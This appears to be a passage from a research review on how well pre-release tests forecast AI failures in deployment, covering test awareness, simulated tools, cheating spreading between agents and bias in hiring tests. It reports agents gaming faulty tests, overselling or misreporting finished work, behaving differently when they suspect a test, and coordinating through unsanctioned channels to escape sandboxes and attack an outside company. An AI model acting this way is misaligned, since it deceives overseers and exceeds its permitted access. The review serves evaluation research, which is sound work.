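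Outside auditors are at a further disadvantage because they usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the judge raised the average error on misaligned behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1 for the paper's three models, and from 3.6 to 4.0 for the post's five. The effect was greatest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled, because the judge can't tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing that it had them.

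Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate for six failures that mostly arise when a model acts as an agent, using tools or carrying out long tasks. These include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that it hasn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report "raw" errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other failures. That ratio can't be on the same scale as their average of 3.6, because the six make up most of the eight misaligned behaviours in that average. The exact size of the difference is therefore unclear, but the forecasts for the six were also significantly worse in a separate statistical test.

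This is probably because WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. An auditor could use WildChat to roughly estimate how often a chatbot produces harassment, but not to predict what a coding agent will do with a company's files.

### Agreement with an adversarial audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and an OpenAI model, given no list of what to look for, judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Anthropic's tool Petri, which by contrast uses long, invented conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight.

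The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, and their rank correlation was 0.973. The researchers had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates.

They offer two explanations and don't know which is right. One is that ordinary conversations provide broad evidence about safety, so a model that behaves well in them is also less likely to misbehave when the stakes are high. The more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score may itself depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. In that case both methods measure general quality, and their agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour.

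Some of the agreement may also be due to time, since both sets of scores follow a similar trend across release dates. Two tests on which newer models generally do better will rank models similarly even if they measure different things. Ranking models from several generations is much easier than predicting how one kind of failure will change between neighbouring versions, and predictions of that change from Challenging Prompts were correct only about half the time.

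The researchers acknowledge that the judge might have favoured OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out that both judges favoured OpenAI's models.

The agreement does give some support to adversarial audits as a way of comparing models, though not as a way of predicting rates.

### What a replay can't show

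The validation covers only one developer's models, and that developer also supplied the conversations and the judge. Using the same judge before and after release makes the comparison fair but can hide forecasting errors. Suppose the replay predicts one real failure per 100,000 replies and five occur, while the judge wrongly flags 20 good replies per 100,000 both times. The judge then flags 21 replies per 100,000 in the replay and 25 after release. These rates differ by a factor of only 1.2, although the real failure rate was five times the forecast. The published errors therefore measure how well the replay predicts the judge's verdicts.

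To detect misaligned behaviour, the judge also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may be less useful in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which an AI monitor flagged 34 runs by Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as seriously misaligned. It also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor didn't recognise.

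Replaying a coding agent's conversations also requires simulating its tools. This approach has been checked once, with encouraging results. The replay predicted more serious misbehaviour with GPT-5.6 than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its staff used GPT-5.6. Both the prediction and the check used data from OpenAI employees, whose work may not resemble that of its customers.

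The method tests one reply at a time. If a new model's answers lead people to ask different questions, the old prefixes won't contain those questions. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement. Even so, testing single replies may miss harms that build up slowly. The replay predicted 10.6 replies per 100,000 that encouraged emotional dependence, and the observed rate was 32.1. Nobody has shown that testing single replies caused this underestimate, and the no-change forecast of 12.6 was nearly as far off.

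OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, because the sample is too small. At that rate, a service that sends 100 million replies a week would still produce 500 failures a week.

The researchers suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the selection with reweighting methods like those described earlier. This would help with rare failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with failures that depend on a new ability. For example, if the new model could make payments and the old one couldn't, the old conversations would contain no requests to send money.

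## Test conditions that change how a system behaves

A developer testing an ability that the old model lacked has to invent the situation, and the new model may behave differently there than it would with customers. It may recognise the test, react to tools that don't work like the real ones, or work alone when customers will run it in a team. Any of these can distort the measured failure rate, even if the inputs are realistic and the judge is always right.

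### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

People use "test awareness" for several things. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked. It may raise the possibility of a test in its own reasoning. Or it may behave differently because it suspects a test. Only the last of these biases a forecast, and it is also the hardest to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Nayan et al., 2026) reports that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently, so a model that is good at spotting tests won't necessarily change its behaviour in them.

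Williams and colleagues measured recognition and mentions by running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on two groups of alignment tests, one for scheming and the other for cheating, and on four tests of ability in coding, mathematics and answering questions. They compared the transcripts with real ChatGPT conversations.

One copy of GPT-5.2, the detector, read each transcript and classified it as a test or real use. Separate copies searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for metagaming, OpenAI's term for any reasoning about the oversight process.

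| Share of transcripts | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels it a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 62–76% | 0.12% |

The detector also labelled at least 98.9% of the ability tests as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork. When the researchers replayed real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

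These figures show that ordinary safety tests are easy to recognise. They don't show that GPT-5.2 recognised them while it was working, because the detector was told to look for tests and could read the whole transcript. They also don't show that its behaviour changed. The study's only evidence on behaviour comes from AI monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions. They more often judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a decision in alignment tests than in replays, but they couldn't observe what the model would have done without that awareness.

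Under some strong assumptions, the middle row can still limit how far a test underestimates the real failure rate. Suppose a model mentions the test in 26.8% of runs and never fails in those, while the other runs fail as often as real use does. The test failure rate is then 73.2% of the real rate, so the forecast is too low by a factor of less than 1.4. If the model instead reasons about oversight in 76% of runs and never fails in those, the factor is about four. If it silently recognises every test and acts on that, the factor has no upper limit.

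### Why the bias can go either way

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes it look too safe. This is the usual worry, but the model may also treat an invented scenario as fiction, in which a harmful act hurts nobody, and so look too dangerous. This overestimate can be much larger when real failures are rare. For example, if a model fails in one real task in 10,000, but takes the test scenario for fiction in a quarter of runs and fails in 10% of those, the test gives a failure rate of about 2.5%, roughly 250 times the real one.

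Researchers can measure the effect by changing a model's awareness that it is being tested while keeping the task the same, and the results so far are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues changed how often a model took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about the test. Knecht and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 on open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

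A more recent experiment suggests that the effect can appear from one version of a model to the next. In November 2026 the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task on which Anthropic's models often cheated and added a line at the start telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A forecaster who had measured the effect on Fable 5.1 would have expected little change in Fable 5.2, when in fact its cheating rate fell by a factor of about five.

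The experiment covered one task over a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. On the other hand, Fable 5.2 may already have suspected it was being tested in some runs without the line, in which case the full effect of awareness is larger than the measured difference.

In the same post, peralice describes giving Fable 5.2 a public coding task with accidental flaws in its scoring. The model exploited the flaws and misreported its solutions, which at first made the judge's correct cheating verdicts look like errors. Peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, although it cheats much less in most of the invented scenarios.

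Other changes to a test can be mistaken for an effect of the model's awareness that it is being tested. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which the prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program available on the computer in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five attempts. Both prompts announced an evaluation, so awareness can't explain the difference. Five attempts are few, though. A model that still used the program 45% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not using it in any of them.

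Developers have begun to publish figures on test awareness, but not yet the ones forecasters need. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored whether signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice. The judge found such a connection in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The paper objects that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the change in behaviour. Forecasts of misbehaviour in deployment should go up if awareness made Mythos 5.2 more careful in those transcripts, and down if it made the model more reckless.

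*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic document about an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. A developer can make tests harder to recognise. It can also try to train a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises them, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. To check for this, testers would run the same task with and without test cues, as peralice did, and repeat the comparison for every new version.

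### Simulated tools

An agent's behaviour depends on what its tools return. If a coding agent runs a program and gets an error, it may fix the program, report the error or falsely claim that the program worked. Testers often can't give an agent the real tools, because the files and online services may have changed since the original task, and because an unreleased model with access to live systems could leak data or delete files.

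Williams and colleagues replaced the agent's tools with another AI model, which writes a plausible result whenever the agent issues a command. They tried this simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 was the agent in the original sessions. GPT-5.5 then continued from the same starting points, with a copy of GPT-5.4 simulating the tools.

To measure how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed a judging model the beginning of a session and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one half the time. At first it picked the simulated one in only 11.6% of cases, but this rose to 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulator more context.

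The added context came from four sources. The simulator had access to the original session, so it could return the same result for the same command. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of past commands and their results, and make read-only queries to network services. Each source seemed to help by itself, and together they helped more.

The original session also contains failures, such as a service that was down that day. Unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulation in which everything worked would probably make an agent look more honest than it is. But the original session is less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, so a model that has started to do something unusual is harder to simulate.

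A score of 49.5% means that one judging model could no longer distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. The researchers adjusted the simulator against that model over eight rounds, strengthening the judge as well, so a different judge might still detect differences. A simulation can also look real but omit a detail that affects what the agent does. It is therefore more relevant to compare how often the agent misbehaves in simulated and real sessions. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, the rates for each kind of misbehaviour were similar to those in the staff's real sessions. This comparison covered only GPT-5.4, the model for which the original sessions were most informative.

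### Agents that see each other's work

Most safety tests give one agent one task, but companies increasingly run agents in teams that read and build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether working in such teams changes how often agents cheat.

The agents had to write code that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass that test only by writing code to fit the fault, which the instructions forbade. It could instead submit correct code or report the problem. Among single agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated.

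In the next experiment, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could open a record of their teammates' earlier code that marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of the gap between 7% and 94% comes from a sentence in the team instructions rather than from teammates. The sentence explained that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated (44%). When team agents had an empty record without the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated (6%). In a later experiment, one accepted cheat in the record raised Luna's rate from 44% to 96%. The sentence about visible tests had nearly as large an effect as a teammate's example, although most testers would consider it harmless.

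Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that the teammate's code shows them a working method they can copy even if it is labeled "rejected". Both explanations may be true.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' previous code, unlabelled. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. On the first problem, where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating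 neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

On the second problem in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the models' ranking may change with the setting.

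For a forecaster, the main consequence is that failures are no longer independent. Suppose each agent in a team of 16 has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, an automatic check accepts the cheats, and every agent reads the record. The chance that at least one agent cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. If 94% of agents cheat after seeing a cheat and 4% cheat after seeing none, the average rate in the second round is about 66%, more than nine times the rate for single agents. Nearly every agent would cheat in about 69% of teams, and almost none would in the rest.

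That calculation depends on how often an agent cheats first, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In one experiment with large teams and empty records, only 2 of 314 agents cheated. The experiments also used only one kind of task, a programming problem with one faulty test. The study is strong evidence that a cheating rate measured in single agents can badly understate the rate in a team, but it doesn't provide a multiplier developers could apply to their own products.

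### When the test does the damage

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym on many agents, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to the summary of their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

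noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives further figures from the investigation: more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' motive was to understand how the scoring system worked. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, a serious problem for any test in which a judge relies on transcripts.

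The break-in was a field outcome because it affected a real company, but it happened before any customer had used the system. A forecast based on the number of customer interactions would have missed it, so developers need a separate forecast for the test itself. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of starting an attack on an outside system, the chance of at least one attack would be about 70%, and Vaid's results suggest that other agents might then join in.

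Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes agents on a web-retrieval task in June that were supposed to have read-only internet access. They found a way to leave about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that agents took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

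These incidents show that the behaviour is possible outside a simulation, and that agents may not be isolated even when a test assumes they are. They are poor evidence of how often customers' agents will do the same, because most customers don't ask their agents to hack or run a thousand of them on one scored test.

Testers can avoid the damage by simulating everything, as the UK's AI Security Institute did before the release of GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute had turned off the filters that would normally block such activity, so the result shows only what the model attempts. A full simulation also brings back the problem of realism, since a model may notice that the targets aren't real.

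### Cheating rates in tests and in real use

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public comparison of how often agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models, gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

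Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. A scenario is only useful for this test if it offers a way to cheat, which many real tasks don't, although Gray Swan describes the test tasks as ordinary. Nobody has published the share of real tasks that offer a comparable opportunity. If it were one in 100, to take an illustrative figure, and agents cheated as often as in the test when they had the opportunity, Astra would cheat in 8 of every 100,000 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 628.

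The average also gives all 25 scenarios the same weight, however common each is in use. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, as would a model that cheated in 4% of the runs of each scenario. If that one scenario were a common task, the first model would cheat far more often in use.

How two models compare depends on which scenarios are tested. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both score 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But on the benchmark that peralice helped build, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

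*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined misbehaviour in 8,600 real sessions. Some came from Transluce's own work and the others from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. An AI judge checked whether agents oversold their work, making it sound more complete or certain than it was, or weakened monitoring or review without permission. It counted a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences. In one example of overselling, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the tests were converted.

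In the table, the ChatGPT figure comes from the replay study's measurements after release.

| Source | What the judge counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and Faisal | Cheating, in 25 invented scenarios | 0.8–62.8% of runs |
| Zhang, public sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |
| Zhang, Transluce's sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% of sessions |
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT | Claiming to have finished work that isn't done | 0.26% of replies |

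The rates in the two groups of real sessions differ by a factor of about 18. Severe cases of weakened monitoring also differed widely, occurring in 1.9% of the public sessions and in at most one of Transluce's 3,671. Different models, tasks and habits could contribute, and Zhang warns that the data don't allow a fair comparison between models. Forecasters therefore can't look up a single rate for real use. A company whose developers work like one group would be badly misled by the other group's figure.

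The units also differ. The public collection has about 63,000 user prompts in 6,000 sessions, roughly ten per session. If each severe case of overselling involved one prompt, 1.8% of sessions would be about 0.17% of prompts. That looks close to the ChatGPT figure, but the two judges used different definitions, and Zhang's counts only severe cases.

Collections of user complaints can't show how often deployed systems misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, which its compilers have not verified. Nobody knows how many sessions went without a report, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures. Testers can still use the collection to decide what to test. An AI classifier labelled 43% of the incidents as overeagerness and only 6% as reward hacking, the kind of cheating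 that Vaid and Gray Swan measured.

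## Bias found in tests and bias in real use

A single answer rarely shows that a system is biased. If a screening program rejects an applicant, nobody can tell from that decision whether it would have accepted the same person under another name. Testers therefore look for bias in two main ways. They run paired tests, in which they give the system two inputs that differ only in a group marker, such as the name on a résumé, and compare the results. They also ask contrived questions designed to elicit answers that rely on a stereotype.

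*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BBQ, a widely used set of contrived questions. The speaker overhears a young man talking to an elderly man, and the model has to say which man has trouble remembering. Nothing in the text answers the question, so a model that picks the elderly man is relying on a stereotype.

A bias test has predictive validity if its results correctly predict a related measurement, such as unequal treatment in use. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues (2023), in *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;*, reviewed 90 bias tests from 77 papers and found little evidence of predictive validity. Of these tests, 61 examined only the underlying language model, not an application built on it. For 22% of the tests, the reviewers couldn't tell what a good result would be. One test uses the prompt "People who came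 from ___ are pirates" and counts a model as biased if it prefers some countries to others. But Somalia has a coast and Austria doesn't, so a preference for Somalia could reflect geography.

### Choosing the least biased model

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether contrived tests, which they call "trick tests", predict bias in realistic writing tasks. They studied the association between gender and occupation in three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

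The first trick test used 3,160 sentences. In one, a physician hires a secretary because "he" is overwhelmed with clients, and the model has to say who "he" is. A matching sentence uses "she" instead. A model that identifies the physician more reliably when the pronoun is "he" counts as stereotyped. For the other two tests, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and scored the likelihood of a male or female next word in two ways.

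The realistic tasks were a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a short profile of a product user with that job, and a paragraph about such a person for someone learning English. The team covered 40 occupations, with 30 texts per occupation from each Llama model and 64 from each Flan-PaLM model. It counted pronouns to classify each text as being about a man or a woman, and calculated three scores:

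stereotype = average of (share that fits the stereotype − share that contradicts it)

neutrality = average of |share male − share female|

skew = average of (share male − share female)

The scores are averaged over occupations, and zero means no bias of that kind. A model can have a skew of zero and still get the worst possible neutrality score if it makes everyone in half of the occupations a man, such as every engineer, and everyone in the other half a woman, such as every nurse.

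Among the Llama models, the one with 13 billion parameters was the least biased on all three trick tests. It was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons on realistic tasks (three tasks, each scored three ways). Picking one of the three models at random would be right in three of the nine on average. The results for Flan-PaLM were similar. A developer who had used the trick tests to choose a Llama model would usually have chosen the wrong one, although nine overlapping comparisons can't rule out a weak relationship between the trick tests and the realistic tasks.

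Results also differed across the realistic tasks, so adding a single realistic test wouldn't solve the problem. A model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write stereotyped user profiles. None of the tasks measured harm. Lum and colleagues suggest that stereotyped stories could influence which jobs children think are open to them, but they didn't test this with children. They also wrote the prompts themselves instead of taking them from real users.

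### Methods that rank models differently

Bias tests disagree even when meant to measure the same thing. Berrayana and colleagues ranked five models for gender and nationality bias using three methods, with the same list of nationalities in each. The first measured accuracy on the BBQ benchmark. In the second, an AI judge rated the models' answers to about 350 loaded questions per category, such as why women "tend to be too dramatic". The third measured how much more positive or negative a model's text became when the researchers changed only the group.

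On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last, second and third by the three methods, respectively. On gender, Google's Flan-T5-XL ranked first with the AI judge and last on tone.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the methods score cautious answers. In one BBQ question, a British guest is rude at a party, and the model is asked who is a rude guest. Llama replied that the question was not answerable, which BBQ counts as a mistake. The AI judge also scored a more careful answer lower when models were asked why men are obsessed with sports. Flan-T5-XL answered "They are competitive" and got 7 out of 10, while a Llama model gave a longer answer about social and historical causes and got 5. The cut-off was 6, so only the Llama model's answer counted as biased. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models in the ranking.

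The 2025 paper *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* found significant differences between two ways of measuring bias across nine models.

Some evidence supports artificial tests. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bias scores from invented sentences correlated strongly with scores from real text, for entities such as politicians, companies and countries. Because this comparison changed the text, whereas Lum and colleagues changed the task, artificial wording may matter less than an artificial task.

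### Hiring tests with more context

In tests of hiring decisions, adding realistic detail has revealed bias that simpler tests missed. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés from IT workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

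With a simple prompt, four open models selected Black and White candidates for interviews at rates that differed by less than about two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page to the prompt. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same setting.

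The commercial models' gap disappeared when the prompt required them to reason before answering, but returned when it also limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. The bias wasn't visible in the models' reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The largest gaps were about 12 points, but these came from the worst of many combinations, so they don't predict the gap at a typical employer. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, and no employer acted on the answers.

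Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a larger test with less context. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictional candidates for real job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Release | Callback rate for White names minus rate for Black names |
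|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

For comparison, a field experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names within the same employer. Of the 14 models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured White names. The others either favoured Black names or had no clear gap. A forecaster who assumed that GPT-3.5's bias would carry over to its successor would have got the direction wrong. However, the sample includes only one model from 2023, so it can't show that models of that time generally favoured White names.

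An average gap can also hide how often a name matters. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15%, but most of these differences cancelled out because they went in both directions. The researchers had turned off the randomness in the models' answers, so the differences came from changing the name. Some may have nothing to do with race, since swapping one White name for another might also change a model's answer.

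The direction of bias may also depend on the decision. Most of the newer models in that study favoured women for callbacks. But when Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries, all five gave higher figures for men. Each of the 2,484 résumés had 12 versions, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The average estimate for the male versions was 0.98% to 2.82% higher, depending on the model and on whether it was assigned the role of an ordinary or senior recruiter. On a salary of $60,000, that is about $590 to $1,690 a year.

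Gender alone doesn't fully explain that difference. The male résumés also used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the wording separately from the gender markers (name, title and pronouns). These markers raised the men's estimates in only four of eight combinations of model and recruiter, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

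### Names in real chats

Most people use chatbots for their own tasks rather than to judge others. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied whether ChatGPT treats users differently depending on their names. They took 1.1 million real prompts from paying users and generated new replies as if the same prompt had come from users with different names, such as Mary and John. An AI judge then decided whether the replies differed in a way that reflected a harmful stereotype, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John.

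Replies vary by chance, so John will sometimes get the nursing suggestion. The researchers therefore subtracted these reversed cases:

net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that reverse it

For gender, the net rate on randomly chosen chats was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, exceeding 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team found no significant differences in the quality of replies. The judge's ratings of gender stereotypes agreed well with people's (a correlation of 0.86), but its ratings comparing Hispanic and White names agreed much less (0.34), so the results on race are less reliable.

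ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. At a net rate of 0.1% in those chats, a service with 100 million conversations a week would have about 15,000 in which the name tipped the reply towards a stereotype. With GPT-4o mini, the rate was about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats as when it came from a user-written profile. The researchers tested only the first message of each chat and say they can't determine the real-world effects. OpenAI still included a first-person fairness evaluation in its safety document for GPT-5.5.

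Bias also becomes harder to detect when few inputs mention a group. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) studied probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a group such as gender from a model's internal activity. A probe's score is the chance that it correctly orders two texts, one from each group, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes scored almost 1.0 when every text contained a group marker, but 0.55 to 0.75 when only some did.

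Most of the drop occurs because many texts lack a clear marker. Suppose 30% of texts contain one. Both texts in a pair then lack a marker 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), and the probe has to guess. Half of those guesses are right, so its score is about 0.51 + 0.49 ÷ 2 = 0.755, even though the model's internal activity is just as revealing as before. A weak result can therefore mean that the test texts had too few clear markers, not that the model is unbiased. Probes also show only that a model represents a group, not that it treats the group differently.

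Name-swap tests keep the user's message the same, so they miss unequal treatment that arises because different groups tend to talk about different things. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) studied real conversations and found that models' answers differed more between users who had discussed different topics than between users who had discussed the same one. Two groups could therefore get different advice even from a model whose answers don't depend on names.

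*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared how chatbots responded to different users. When users expressed a belief, GPT-4.1 agreed with women 19 percentage points more often than with men. The subgroups were small, the analysis was exploratory, and the women may have expressed different beliefs from the men.

### Small gaps over many decisions

A bias test can overstate or understate the problem in real use, often depending on the number of real decisions involved. Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer to 40% of questions about which of two strangers is bad at maths. If one conversation in a million contains such a question, a chatbot will give 40 stereotyped answers in a week of 100 million conversations. Reweighting the test results by real use, as described earlier, corrects this kind of overstatement.

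Suppose a screening model selects 50% of applicants from one group and 48% of equally qualified applicants from another. If 100,000 people from each group apply, the model selects 2,000 fewer people from the second group.

A small test would probably miss that gap. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 Turbo made different decisions on 5.8% of the pairs. At that level of variation, a test with 100 pairs has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, more than twice the size of the gap. Testers would need about 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it, and a red teamer who tries twenty résumés by hand would have almost no chance.

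How serious a gap is depends on how common the outcome is, as well as on the number of applicants. In a 2004 experiment, résumés with White-sounding names received callbacks only about 3.2 percentage points more often than résumés with Black-sounding names. But callbacks were rare, so the résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more of them.

### Cut-offs and human reviewers

Many screening systems produce a score, and the employer decides the score an applicant needs to pass. This cut-off changes the gap in pass rates between groups even if the scores stay the same. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the model scores one group a tenth of a standard deviation lower on average.

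| Cut-off selects | Selected from the lower-scored group | Fewer selected per 100,000 | Selection rate relative to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the other group | 46.0% | 4,000 | 92% |
| 10% of the other group | 8.4% | 1,600 | 84% |
| 1% of the other group | 0.76% | 240 | 76% |

A stricter cut-off reduces the number of people affected but increases the relative disadvantage. It can therefore seem fairer to testers who report only the difference in percentage points, and less fair to those who report only the ratio. A model that rejects everybody has no gap at all. Karvonen and Marks had to use an older model for their test of the "top 10%" instruction because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly all candidates.

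The table assumes that the cut-off doesn't affect the scores. That may be wrong for a language model, because asking it for only the best candidates can change how it scores each one.

Human reviewers often follow a biased model rather than correct it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that preferred certain races. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when it was moderately biased.

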